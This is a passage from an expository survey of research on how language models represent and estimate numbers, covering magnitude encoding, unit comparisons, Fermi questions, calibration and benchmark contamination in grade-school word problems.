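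A question about how similar two numbers are doesn't specify whether to compare them as quantities or as text, so an answer that mixes the two is not necessarily wrong. Marjieh and colleagues therefore added a task with a right answer. The model has to choose which of two test tubes, at 685 and 791 parts per million, is closer to a target concentration of 785. The right choice is 791, but 685 shares more digits with the target. Llama 3.1 8B chose wrongly in 36.9% of such problems, and in 47.0% when the numbers had five digits. The larger Llama 3.1 70B did so in 11.4% and 19.0%, and GPT-4o almost never did (0.02% and 0.41%). GPT-4o's similarity ratings had also mixed numerical and textual distance, so a model can encode numbers partly as strings with almost no effect on its decisions.

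A second study by Cacioli qualified the first one's finding of a smooth logarithmic scale. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (Cacioli, 2026) tested six models, including versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen, and looked for a jump where numbers gain a digit. A logarithmic scale with an extra gap between 9 and 10 fitted better than a smooth one in every layer in the main analysis. Adding a gap between 99 and 100 improved the fit even more. For Llama 3 8B, the best correlation for numbers from 70 to 130 rose from 0.44 to 0.68. Llama stores both 9 and 10 as single tokens, so the jump at 10 can't come only from an extra token.

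A vector with thousands of values has room for several of these encodings at once. Hu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math represented a number's size and whether it was odd or even along almost perpendicular directions, so the model could change one with little effect on the other. Probes can miss encodings they were not designed to find. For instance, *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) describes probes that recovered values much more accurately once they allowed for wave-like encodings.

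Cacioli tried to measure which encoding dominates. Logarithmic size accounted for 55% to 63% of the variation in internal distances, against 8% to 15% for the number of digits. But the number of digits is only a small part of what Levy and Geva's code would store. Different tasks may also rely on different encodings, since a compressed scale is enough to tell 300 from 600 but an exact sum needs the digits.

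### A small model that had never seen text

Ratio effects can appear even in a model that hasn't learned from human writing. For *Learning to Learn a Language*, Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026) trained a 300-million-parameter model only on artificial sequences from randomly generated programs. In October 2026 they reported what it could learn about numbers from examples in its prompt.

Researchers gave a language model up to 8,192 solved comparisons of three-digit numbers, then tested it on new pairs. With all 8,192 examples, its accuracy was 0.97 when one number was half the other, but fell to 0.68 when the ratio was 14 to 15. Because every number had three digits, the model couldn't use length as a cue.

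The model could still compare only first digits. This method is always right when one three-digit number is half the other, because the two never share a first digit. At a ratio of 14 to 15, about 65% of pairs share a first digit if the larger number is drawn uniformly from the available range. A model that guessed on those pairs would score about 68%, the same as the reported result. So we can't tell from these scores whether the model had a sense of magnitude or had only learned to read the first digit.

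Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich also tested approximate addition by asking whether the sum of two numbers exceeded a third. The third number was always larger than either of the other two, so comparing it with just one of them would not help. It had as many digits as the sum. Accuracy fell from 0.93 to 0.62 as the sum and the third number drew closer. This task is harder to do from first digits alone, but adding them would still give a rough answer that is wrong mainly in close cases.

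### Estimates and shortcuts

People also use their sense of numbers to avoid long calculations. To work out 98 × 14, they can take 100 × 14 and subtract 2 × 14, which gives 1,400 − 28 = 1,372. 73 × 14 has no equally simple shortcut. *SenseMath* (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models distinguish problems that have such a shortcut from those that don't.

The benchmark has 4,800 multiple-choice problems built from 400 templates, 50 for each of eight kinds of shortcut. These include rounding to estimate a product, spotting terms that nearly cancel, ruling out impossible answers, and comparing fractions by their distance from a familiar value (11/12 is larger than 10/11 because it is closer to 1). Each template appears with numbers of 2, 4, 8 and 16 digits, and in three matched versions. The strong version has an effective shortcut, the weak version has one that helps but leaves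 more work, and the control is meant to have none.

Some of these shortcuts require an estimate, but others, such as the one for 98 × 14, give an exact answer. SenseMath therefore tests whether a model notices useful relationships between numbers, a broader skill than a sense of magnitude.

Zhuang and colleagues tested two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, and three open models (Llama 3.1 8B and the 8- and 30-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3). These models were already older or smaller than the leading ones when the study appeared in April 2026, so the results don't show what leading models can do. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, the models used shortcuts in 20% to 39% of their answers to strong four-digit problems. When it asked them to use number sense and easy calculations, they used shortcuts in 68% to 86%. GPT-4.1-mini, one of the tested models, was also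 used to classify which answers counted as shortcuts.

The number-sense prompt, which encouraged shortcuts, raised GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy most on eight-digit problems, by 15 percentage points. Averaged over all lengths, the model gained 9 points on both strong problems and controls. If shortcuts explained the improvement, the controls should have gained less. Another possible explanation is the limit of 512 tokens per answer, which long step-by-step working could exceed and brief reasoning would not. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-30B improved somewhat more on strong problems than on controls, which is consistent with shortcuts helping. Qwen3-8B barely changed on strong problems and lost 8 to 10 points on the other two versions.

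In another test, the models had to decide whether a problem had a much faster solution than step-by-step calculation:

| Model | Recognised a shortcut in strong problems | Recognised its absence in controls |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 89% | 16% |
| Qwen3-30B | 97% | 4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 98% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83% | 21% |

GPT-4o-mini had the highest overall score, 66%, even though it answered yes every time, regardless of the problem. Zhuang and colleagues conclude that models severely overuse shortcuts.

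Some of the controls do have shortcuts, though. One is 33 × 87, with the options 3031, 2973, 3187 and 2871. The answer must end in 1, because 3 × 7 = 21, and it must be less than 33 × 90 = 2970. Only 2871 fits, although the benchmark's explanation says that none of the options can be ruled out. Another control is 47 × 40, which many people could do in their heads. A model that answers yes to these isn't clearly wrong, so the table probably overstates how badly the models judged.

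The models also had to write new pairs of problems, one with a given shortcut and one without. A program checked six requirements, including that the answers were correct and that the shortcut worked. In 96 attempts each, Qwen3-30B met all six requirements 23 times and Llama 3.1 8B only twice. The models most often failed to write a problem where the shortcut worked. They produced problems such as 4,800 × 2,100, which has round numbers but still takes some calculation. Most attempts met four or five requirements, so the low totals partly reflect how strict the test was.

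### Number sense or number frequencies?

When a model's errors resemble people's, the cause could be a noisy sense of magnitude or how often different numbers appear in text. Cacioli counted about 6 million mentions of whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 in 500,000 web documents. The frequency of a number n was roughly proportional to 1/n⁰·⁷⁷, which makes 10 about six times as common as 100. Models are therefore trained much more on small numbers.

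The frequencies of numbers in text could explain how a model acquires a sense of magnitude. Efficient coding theory holds that a system with limited capacity should devote more of it to common values. When a number's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its size, the best scale is close to logarithmic. Cacioli suggests that text statistics alone may produce this scale in language models, but did not test the idea by training models on text with different number frequencies.

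A more sceptical view is that models simply make fewer mistakes with familiar numbers, as GPT-J did in multiplication. But when Cacioli compared the numbers with 26 nouns of similar frequency, the distances between the nouns' vectors tracked their meanings and were almost unrelated to frequency. Frequency alone therefore does not produce an orderly scale, though this result concerns the internal vectors, not the errors. To rule out familiarity as a cause of the errors, a tester would have to build the close and distant pairs from equally common numbers.

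Ratio effects could also come from digit reading, which well-chosen pairs of numbers can distinguish from a sense of magnitude. For example, 498 and 502 are close but have different first digits, while 412 and 488 are further apart but share a first digit. A model with a noisy sense of magnitude should do worse on the first pair, while one that often stops at the first digit should do worse on the second.

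Levy and Geva ran a similar test with pairs of numbers below 1,000 that differed in only one digit. If Llama 3 8B relied on a noisy sense of magnitude, it should have made by far the most mistakes when only the units differed, as in 121 and 122. It got 6% of those pairs wrong, compared with 3% when only the tens differed and 8% when only the hundreds differed. Closeness in value did not explain its errors, so it probably compared these numbers by their digits. That doesn't rule out a sense of magnitude, because a model can compare ordinary numerals without using one. The same pairs in mixed formats would be a better test.

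## What do questions about measurements test?

Comparisons of measurements can also mix units and number formats. Between 110 cm and 1.2 m, the larger number belongs to the shorter length, so a model can't find the answer from the digits alone. Answering "What does a lion weigh?" requires a stored fact, or a guess if the model doesn't have one. Answering "How many pennies would cover Pennsylvania?" requires building an estimate from several smaller ones. A model can be good at one of these tasks and poor at the others.

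### Is 110 cm longer than 1.2 m?

In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) gave seven open models from the Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families pairs of lengths or masses and asked which was larger. The models had 4 to 32 billion parameters, so none was a leading model, and they had to answer directly. The numbers ranged from 0.001 to 10,000, and the units were metric, imperial or a mixture.

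To measure how close each comparison was, the researchers defined the quantity margin:

Quantity margin = log₁₀(r₁) − log₁₀(r₂) + log₁₀(s₁) − log₁₀(s₂)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the two numbers, and s₁ and s₂ are the sizes of their units, measured in a common unit such as the metre. A positive margin means the first quantity is larger. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, the margin is 2.04 − 0.08 − 2 − 0, or about −0.04, so 1.2 m is slightly longer. At a margin of 0.2, one quantity is about 1.6 times the other, and at a margin of 1 it is ten times as large.

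All seven models became less accurate as the margin approached zero. In the detailed results, mostly for Qwen3-4B-Base, accuracy was 100% at margins between 1 and 2 in either direction, about 88% between 0.2 and 0.5, and 75% to 79% within 0.2. This pattern resembles the ratio effect in people, but Sasaki and colleagues found a different explanation for it.

They fitted formulas to predict how strongly the model preferred one answer over the other. The table shows R², the share of the variation in this preference that each predictor explained on new pairs of metric lengths:

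| Predictor | All pairs | Margin within 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Which number is larger and which unit is larger | 0.817 | 0.763 |
| The two lengths on a common scale | 0.692 | 0.035 |
| The quantity margin | 0.690 | 0.022 |

In close comparisons, the true margin explained almost none of the variation, while the separate number and unit cues still explained about three-quarters. The narrow range of margins doesn't account for the margin's poor result, because the margin would have an R² of about 0.75 if a model got every close comparison right with equal confidence and the margins were evenly spread.

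When two metric units differ and the margin is within 0.2, the larger number always comes with the smaller unit, so the cues point to different answers. A model that relies on these cues will favour the same one whichever length is greater, and so will be right about half the time. But when both lengths have the same unit, comparing the numbers is the correct method, so part of the good fit may be harmless.

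Easy pairs seldom expose this weakness. Suppose a tester draws numbers evenly across the powers of ten from 0.001 to 10,000 and gives each pair two different units from millimetres, centimetres, metres and kilometres. A model that ignored the numbers and always picked the larger unit would be right 83% of the time. To test conversion, the pairs need different units and nearly equal lengths, and the longer length should have the larger number in half of them. For example, the longer length has the larger number in 130 cm against 1.2 m, but the smaller number in 110 cm against 1.2 m.

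Sasaki and colleagues also changed the model's activations. They located the parts that carried the number and unit differences, replaced them with values from other comparisons, and checked whether the model gave the answer these values implied. On matched examples it gave that answer 89% of the time, compared with 81% when they instead replaced the two lengths on a common scale, and chance was 50%. The model therefore seems to hold some information on a common scale too, and they accept that heuristics and exact conversion may coexist.

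These results apply to direct answers. When a related model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, wrote out its reasoning, it often converted the units explicitly. Asked to compare 4.597 cm with 46.431 mm, it converted the first to 45.97 mm and chose correctly.

### The same problem in another unit

A tester can also keep a problem the same and change only the unit. In *Same Quantity, Different Answer*, Atta-Duncan (2026) did this with 1,000 short word problems, giving the quantities in a smaller unit but asking for the answer in the original one. Four of the five systems tested, GPT-OSS-20B and three versions of Qwen3.5, got 97.1% to 99.9% of the converted problems right. Mistral Small 4 fell from 98.0% to 69.9%.

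Of Mistral's 301 errors, 265 were off by an exact power of ten. In one problem, a carpenter cuts 11 boards, each 330 centimetres long, and the model has to give the total length in metres. Mistral correctly worked out 3630 centimetres, then answered 3630 metres. A rough sense of size should have ruled out this answer, because it makes the total length of the 11 boards more than three kilometres.

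Because the quantities and the question stayed the same, the drop reflects the change of unit. It doesn't show that Mistral couldn't convert, since the model got 98.0% right when it had to add two volumes, though only 44.3% when it had to multiply a length. Mistral also wrote a median of only 11 tokens per converted problem, compared with 168 to 205 for the Qwen models, so it had less room to work out the conversion.

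A much larger apparent failure came from the marking program, which didn't recognise answers such as 1.494 × 10⁴ and gave GPT-OSS-20B 1.7% on problems in scientific notation. The score rose to 98.8% once Atta-Duncan had the program accept that form.

### What does a lion weigh?

A model has to remember a lion's weight or guess it from similar animals, as with the number of legs on a bird. Early tests of this kind of knowledge asked for comparisons. In *Verb Physics*, Forbes and Choi (2017) studied what verbs imply about objects. For example, if x threw y, x is probably larger than y. Their dataset has 3,656 pairs of objects, which people compared by size, weight, strength, rigidity and speed.

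Elazar, Mahabal and colleagues (2019) found in *How Large Are Lions?* that about 96% of the test items included an object that also appeared in the training items. A model could therefore learn that ships are big and apply this to every pair with a ship in it. When the researchers split the data so that no object appeared in both the training and test items, the best model's accuracy fell from 76% to 71%. Many of the comparisons also made little sense, such as whether a friend is stronger than a bed. After people relabelled 7,322 of the comparisons, the researchers discarded 59.5% of them.

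Elazar and colleagues then searched billions of web pages for measurements, recorded which words appeared nearby, and compared objects by their median values. This method involves no reasoning, but it got 87.7% right on an existing set of 486 size comparisons, where a trained model got 85.8%. A high score on that set is therefore weak evidence that a model does more than recall stored facts. The method got only 62% right on a new set that paired things of the same kind, where the differences were often smaller.

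Text is also a skewed record of the world, because people write more about exceptional things. The web measurements implied average temperatures of 58.8 °C for Turkey and 57.7 °C for Libya. Whether an answer counts as right can also depend on who marks it. Raters in India accepted 58% of the price ranges, compared with 76% for raters in the United States. They disagreed, for example, about whether a suit could cost more than $1,000.

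Some facts about objects have exact answers. In *Birds have four legs?!*, Lin, Lee and colleagues (2020) tested models on such facts with NumerSense, which removes the number word from sentences such as "A bird usually has two legs" and asks the model to fill the gap. On the 1,131 original sentences, the best model, a version of RoBERTa with extra training, got 54.1% right, and people got 89.7% without looking anything up. The model's score fell to 47.5% when the test included versions with an added adjective, such as "round" before "wheels".

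These models are long out of date, but one of the checks is still useful. Lin and colleagues put 1,000 random words into the sentence "a … usually has … legs". BERT-Large gave "four" an average probability of 39.3%, more than twice that of any other number. A model that defaults to "four" may predict that a dog has four legs without having learned anything about dogs. A tester can detect this default only by including animals with other numbers of legs, or words that name no animal.

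### The same fact in dollars, pounds and jin

A model that can give a price per kilogram and the number of kilograms in a pound should also be able to give the price per pound. In *On Generalization across Measurement Systems*, Bui, Park and colleagues (2025) tested this by asking models for national income per person, food prices and distances between cities, each in many units, including the Chinese jin (a weight) and li (a distance). The score was 100 minus the average percentage error, with each error capped at 100%.

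With food prices from countries that use kilograms, Llama 3.3 70B scored 57 per kilogram and 29 per pound. The scoring rule makes the gap look worse than it might, because a model that knew the exact price per kilogram but gave it as the price per pound would be 120% off and score zero. All seven models in the study have since been superseded. The table shows approximate average scores, calculated from the percentage changes that Bui and colleagues report:

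| Models and quantity | Usual unit, direct | Other units, direct | Other units, written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, income (dollars) | 75 | 21 | 75 |
| Large, food prices (kilograms) | 54 | 22 | 50 |
| Large, distances (kilometres) | 73 | 31 | 70 |
| Small, income (dollars) | 53 | 12 | 30 |
| Small, food prices (kilograms) | 32 | 22 | 28 |
| Small, distances (kilometres) | 57 | 21 | 33 |

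Written reasoning nearly closed the gap for the large models, with at least 70 billion parameters, so they must have known most of the facts and conversion rates but had trouble combining them in a direct answer. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2024) also found in *NUMCoT* that written reasoning clearly helped with units. The small models still scored well below their usual level for income and distances, so they may have lacked some of the conversion rates or made arithmetic mistakes.

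Bui and colleagues separated these steps by asking for the fact, the conversion rate and the calculation in turn. The large models then did almost as well in other currencies as in dollars, while the small ones still scored about 31% lower. Language didn't explain the gap, because Llama 3.3 70B still scored 38 points lower than for dollars when asked in Korean for incomes in won. Models also did better with the currencies of rich countries, which suggests a frequency effect like the one in GPT-J's conversions between units of time.

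Testers can use the same idea without knowing the right answer, by checking whether a model's answers agree. If a model gives a lion's weight as 190 kg, it should give about 419 lb when asked for pounds. But agreement doesn't make the weight correct, and English text often gives animals' weights in both units, so a model could have stored the two numbers separately. Jin, a Chinese unit of weight, would be a better choice than pounds. If the tester also supplies the conversion rate, a missing rate can't explain a failure.

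### Objects that no text describes

Another way to limit recall is to ask about a particular object. *Ill-Posed by Design* (2026) has 10,813 questions about the sizes of objects in photographs, such as the height of a microwave. For 331 questions about cluttered scenes, the researchers measured the objects with a tape. A single photograph often doesn't determine an object's size, because a small object nearby can look the same as a large one further away. Training text is unlikely to give the height of the particular microwave in a photograph, but a model may know how tall microwaves usually are and could come close without using the picture. The test therefore needs objects of unusual size to show whether the model used the picture.

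Invented objects would separate recall from estimation more clearly. Suppose a tester asks for the weight of a life-size lion carved from solid cork. A 190 kg lion has a volume of about 0.19 cubic metres, since animals are about as dense as water. Cork weighs roughly 200 kg per cubic metre, so the carving would weigh about 40 kg. A model that answered 190 kg would have recalled the animal's weight and ignored the material. The right answer still depends on stored facts about lions and cork, but the model has to combine them in a way it has probably not seen.

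### Fermi questions

Questions that need this kind of combination are called Fermi questions, after the physicist Enrico Fermi. To estimate how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania, a model can divide the state's area, about 1.2 × 10¹¹ square metres, by the area of a penny, about 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ square metres. That gives about 4 × 10¹⁴ pennies.

This question comes from FermiEval, a benchmark that Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues built from public Science Olympiad questions (*LLMs are Overconfident*, 2025). The benchmark's answers are powers of ten. For the pennies it lists 10¹³, which is about 40 times too small, so a model that did the calculation properly would lose marks.

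It is also hard to tell from a final estimate how the model reached it. The model may have chosen the wrong quantities to combine, recalled one of them incorrectly, or made an arithmetic mistake, and two errors can cancel out. It may also have recalled the answer instead of calculating it. For *Wisdom Of The (AI) Crowd* (2026), researchers first considered questions about historical dates and celebrities' ages, then chose Fermi questions and economic forecasts because models were less likely to have stored the answers.

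Scores on Fermi questions should be compared with a simple baseline. Kalyan, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *How Much Coffee Was Consumed During EMNLP 2019?*, found that answering 1,000 to every question scored 0.22, which means the answer was off by a factor of 100 to 1,000 on average. A small network trained to guess a number from the question's wording scored 0.32. Both did better than T5, a large language model of the time.

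### Errors that models share

If a model's guesses scatter around the right value, averaging many of them will bring the estimate closer. If they cluster around a wrong value, averaging won't help. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured which of these happens. They collected 2.51 million answers to 529 Fermi questions from 15 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They measured each error in orders of magnitude:

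Error = log₁₀(estimate) − log₁₀(true value)

A tenfold overestimate has an error of 1 order of magnitude. Depending on the model, only 12% to 34% of individual answers were within half an order of magnitude, and 30% to 63% were off by a factor of more than 100.

For the median model, 90.6% of the variance in the errors came from mistakes that the model repeated whenever it answered the same question, so averaging 30 answers reduced the error by only 1.7%. If the answers had scattered evenly around the truth, averaging would have reduced it by 74% to 79%. Letting the models see each other's answers and revise their own made them agree far more, but left the repeated errors almost unchanged. Agreement between answers is therefore poor evidence that an estimate is right.

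Different models also tended to make the same mistakes. All 15 overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, with the crossover at about 10⁶. If a model's error falls by 0.3 orders of magnitude for each tenfold increase in the true value, which is within the range the researchers found, it would estimate a true value of 1,000 as about 10,000 and a billion as about 150 million.

This pull towards the middle doesn't prove that models have a compressed sense of magnitude. Anyone unsure of an answer may sensibly guess closer to the middle, and a model that always answered a million would show the strongest pull. The pull explained only about 17% of the repeated error. After the researchers removed its effect, the errors of different models still had a correlation of 0.60 to 0.69. Similar training text, the questions themselves or mistakes in the answer key could explain this correlation.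 Fortuna and Bertalanič flagged 5.5% of the listed answers as possibly wrong, too few for such mistakes to be the main cause.

One experiment helped to separate arithmetic from the choice of what to multiply by having the models list the factors and a program multiply them, which removed any arithmetic mistakes. The average error rose by 0.54 orders of magnitude, and the share of answers off by more than a factor of 100 rose from 51.5% to 66.9%. The models evidently had the most difficulty choosing or estimating the factors, and multiplying several bad factors can produce a larger error than a single bad guess.

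The study is a limited test of building estimates from parts. One of its two main prompts told the model to give its answer before its reasoning, so the reasoning couldn't have shaped the estimate. A rerun with only the other prompt gave a similar share of repeated error, 91.5%. None of the models was a leading one, and all had extended reasoning switched off.

### Does a model know how uncertain it is?

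A good estimator should also indicate how far off an estimate might be. Epstein and colleagues asked models for ranges that they were 90%, 95% or 99% sure contained the answer. A well-calibrated model's 99% ranges would contain the answer 99% of the time, but these models' 99% ranges did so only about 65% of the time on average. The main models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, were small and are now out of date.

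GPT-4o-mini's ranges hardly became more reliable as its stated confidence rose:

| Stated confidence | Ranges the model gave | Ranges from its probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% |
| 95% | 59% | 89% |
| 99% | 64% | 90% |

For the last column, the researchers built the ranges themselves instead of asking the model for them. They took the probability the model gave to each possible power of ten and included the likeliest ones until they reached the required total. These ranges contained the answer much more often than the model's stated ranges, so the model's probabilities held information about its uncertainty that the stated ranges left out. Epstein and colleagues suggest that a model's stated range draws on only part of the range of plausible answers each time and leaves out the extremes, though they did not test this by looking inside a model.

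A model could contain every answer by giving enormous ranges, so the researchers also used the Winkler score, which penalises width as well as misses. Lower is better:

Score = width of the range + (2 / α) × distance from the range to the answer

Here α is the allowed rate of misses, such as 0.10 for a 90% range, and the distance is zero if the range contains the answer. If the answer is 10¹¹ and the model gives a 90% range from 10⁸ to 10¹⁰, the width is 2 and the miss is 1, so the score is 2 + 20 = 22. A range from 10⁸ to 10¹² would score 4. By this measure, the ranges from GPT-4o-mini's probabilities were better at 95% and 99% but worse at 90%, where their extra width added more to the score than it took off the penalty for misses.

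The researchers also corrected a model's ranges by widening them all by the same amount. They chose the amount by checking how far the answers to a separate set of questions fell outside the model's ranges. This brought coverage close to the stated levels, but a uniform correction can't show that the model can distinguish its doubtful estimates from its reliable ones.

Good coverage would not prove skill at estimation either. The Science Olympiad questions are public, and a model that had memorised the answers could give narrow ranges that were nearly always right. Testing whether a model can judge its own estimates requires new questions.

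## What do word problems show when their numbers are changed?

Published questions cause similar trouble in tests that use school word problems. In one problem, Judy teaches five dance classes every weekday and eight on Saturday. Each class has 15 students, who pay $15 each, and the model must find how much she makes in a week. It has to recognise that she teaches five classes on each of five days, set up the calculation as (5 × 5 + 8) × 15 × 15, and work it out as $7,425. A score based only on final answers doesn't distinguish between an answer of $2,925, which suggests that the model counted only one weekday, and $7,435, which suggests an arithmetic slip.

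Judy's problem comes from GSM8K, which OpenAI published in 2021. Its 7,473 training problems and 1,319 test problems need only the four basic operations. By mid-2024 the best models scored above 95%. But the questions and answers are public, so copies can end up in the text that models train on, which is called contamination. A model may then answer $7,425 without reading, planning or calculating anything. Researchers have tried to avoid this problem by writing new problems of the same kind and by putting new numbers into the old ones.

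### New problems of the same kind

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, had people write 1,205 new problems (GSM1k) without help from language models. They matched the problems to GSM8K in number of steps and size of answer, and initially kept them private. To check that the two sets were alike, they showed people four GSM8K problems and one new one. People picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. People also solved about four problems in 15 minutes from either set.

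Some 2024 models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8k. Almost every Phi and Mistral model showed a gap, but the leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models did about equally well on both sets. Even models with large gaps could solve new problems. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, scored 6 points lower on GSM1k but still solved more than half of it.

Models with larger gaps also tended to assign a higher probability to the exact text of GSM8K's test questions, which suggests that some had been trained on them. But the link was loose, and the Llemma models had almost no gap even though their developers had found a few GSM8K questions in the training data. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers may also collect training problems that resemble GSM8K, or release whichever version of a model scores best on it. Either practice could produce a gap even if the model had memorised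 no answers.

### One problem with four sets of numbers

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates. Each template had blanks for the names and numbers, along with rules to keep the answers sensible. They filled in each template 50 times to make 5,000 problems.

One of the original problems is about toys. A child has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings, and a new tube of bouncy balls brings the total to 62. To find the number of balls, a model has to add the first three numbers and subtract the result from the total: 62 − (31 + 8 + 9) = 14. Here is the original with three possible variants:

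| Version | Blocks | Animals | Rings | Total | Balls (answer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 31 | 8 | 9 | 62 | 14 |
| Same number of digits | 27 | 6 | 5 | 64 | 26 |
| GSM-Symbolic's ranges | 74 | 58 | 93 | 352 | 127 |
| Millions | 1,482,915 | 1,907,264 | 2,218,730 | 8,355,097 | 2,746,188 |

The wording and the plan stay the same throughout, so a model that had stored only the answer 14 would fail all three variants.

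Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 models, which wrote out their reasoning after seeing eight solved examples. These are some of the results, all for models that are now out of date:

| Model | 100 original problems | GSM-Symbolic |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0% | 79.1% |
| Llama 3 8B (instruct version) | 74.0% | 74.6% |
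| Phi-2 | 53.0% | 41.4% |

Changing only the names affected accuracy less than changing the numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested contamination as one explanation for the drops in accuracy. They also hypothesised that the models copy reasoning steps from their training data and can't reason logically.

### How much of the drop is chance?

The scores on the original problems come from only 100 questions. If a model has a probability p of solving each of N questions independently, then:

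Standard deviation of the number correct = √(N × p × (1 − p))

Phi-3.5-mini scored 88% on the 100 original questions, with a standard error of about 3.2 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for that score runs from about 80% to 93%, which includes the model's GSM-Symbolic score of 82.1%.

In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025), Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov applied this reasoning to all 25 models. Tested individually, 21 models showed no statistically significant change, three did significantly worse on the variants, and one did better. When they tested seven models from different families together, they found weak evidence of a general decline.

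Mirzadeh and colleagues later agreed that the drops aren't significant under these assumptions, but rejected the assumptions. In their view, someone who understands a problem should solve it every time, so it makes no sense to treat each answer as a weighted coin toss. That would be true of a perfect reasoner, but a model that sometimes makes arithmetic mistakes will get some variants wrong by chance even if it always plans correctly.

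A better test compares each problem with its own variants, because some problems are harder than others regardless of their numbers. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open models and analysed them this way. Eight showed a significant change. Chance alone would produce about one at the usual 5% threshold, so some of the changes were probably real.

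Their rerun also casts doubt on one of the largest original drops. Mirzadeh and colleagues reported that the base version of Gemma 7B fell from 50% on the originals to 25.6% on the variants, but in the rerun its change wasn't significant. The instruct version, which has extra training to follow instructions, scored 33% on the originals and the same 25.6% on the variants, with the same spread, so one of the two variant results may be a copy of the other.

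### How much is harder arithmetic?

Another problem with the toy template is that its variants are harder to calculate than the original question. GSM-Symbolic chooses a total between 100 and 500 and an answer between 85 and 200, so it can never produce the original values of 62 and 14.

Ivanova and colleagues measured how well two models added numbers of different lengths, then estimated how often each would get every calculation in the toy problem right. For Phi-3.5-mini, the estimate was 82.1% with GSM-Symbolic's ranges and 86.6% with ranges closer to the original numbers. This 4.5-point difference is most of the 5.9 points the model lost on the whole benchmark. For Llama 3 8B, the difference was less than one point. These estimates cover a single template, which may not be typical.

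Długosz and colleagues found that larger numbers were more common throughout GSM-Symbolic than in the original problems. They measured the load of each problem by adding up the logarithms of its numbers:

γ = Σ log₁₀(n)

Here n is each whole number written in digits. The toy problem has a γ of 5.1 with its original numbers, 8.1 with the GSM-Symbolic numbers in the table, and 25.7 with the numbers in the millions. After Długosz and colleagues allowed for γ, four of the eight significant changes were no longer significant. Phi-2's drop also disappeared when the model wrote its solutions as code and a computer did the arithmetic.

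Arithmetic errors don't explain every drop, however. Mirzadeh and colleagues checked the calculations that Gemma 2 9B wrote in its solutions and found 98.9% correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on GSM-Symbolic. In a problem with four calculations, that difference would lower accuracy by only about 2 points, but the model's accuracy fell by 8. Długosz and colleagues found no explanation for this model's drop except patterns learned in training. But the drop was no longer significant when they reworded the solved examples in the prompt, so it may have been sensitive to the prompt's format.

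*Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Shrestha, Kim and Ross, 2025) separated planning from calculation more directly. Its tool, GSM-Ranges, rewrites 100 GSM8K problems at six levels. The first level keeps the number of digits the same, and the last uses numbers between 1 million and 10 million. In one last-level problem, for example, Judy teaches 3,124,213 classes every weekday. When a problem involves multiplication, the tool enlarges only one of the factors so that the answer stays manageable.

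When a model got a problem wrong, GPT-4o translated its reasoning into a short program. If the program gave the right answer, the plan was sound and the mistake was in the arithmetic or in copying a number. Otherwise, the mistake counted as a logical error. A manual check of 200 responses found that this method had classified 197 correctly.

Larger numbers led to more logical errors, even though the steps needed to solve the problems stayed the same. Between the first and last levels, the logical error rate rose by 14 percentage points for Gemma 2 2B, 10 for WizardMath 7B and about 4 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, but hardly changed for GPT-4o. Shrestha and colleagues suspect that large numbers are rare in the word problems that models train on. Unrealistic quantities, such as three million dance classes a day, could also have contributed.

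The first level is the fairest test of memorisation, because the arithmetic stays about as hard as before. Gemma 2 2B's logical error rate was 6 points higher at this level than on the original problems, and GPT-4o's was about 1 point higher. Llama 3.2 3B and Phi-3 Mini made fewer logical errors on the new numbers. The comparison uses only 100 original problems, so differences of this size could be due to chance.

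### Finishing a question from its first few words

Researchers can also look for contamination by showing a model part of a question and checking whether it can supply the rest. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, did this with MATH-500, a public set of 500 mathematics problems that are harder than GSM8K's. The opening "For how many positive integers n > 1 is" doesn't give enough information to work out the answer, but Qwen2.5-7B completed the question word for word from it and answered correctly.

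When given the first 60% of each problem, the related model Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer in 53.6%. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. Qwen also recalled older questions better, completing six of the 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, but none of the 30 from 2025. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports signs of contamination in the newer Qwen3-8B too, but not in Llama or OLMo models.

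For comparison, Wu and colleagues needed problems that could not have leaked, so they built RandomCalculation, a program that generates arithmetic expressions with 1 to 20 steps. The expressions use the whole numbers from 0 to 100 and their fractions, squares and cubes. When the Qwen2.5 models used their standard chat format, their accuracy fell steadily as the number of steps grew.

Reinforcement learning trains a model by making answers that earn a reward more likely. Other researchers had found that it improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's performance on MATH-500 even when the rewards were random, and so unrelated to whether the answers were right. On RandomCalculation, only correct rewards produced a steady improvement. Wu and colleagues conclude that training with random rewards had mainly helped the model retrieve answers it had already stored.

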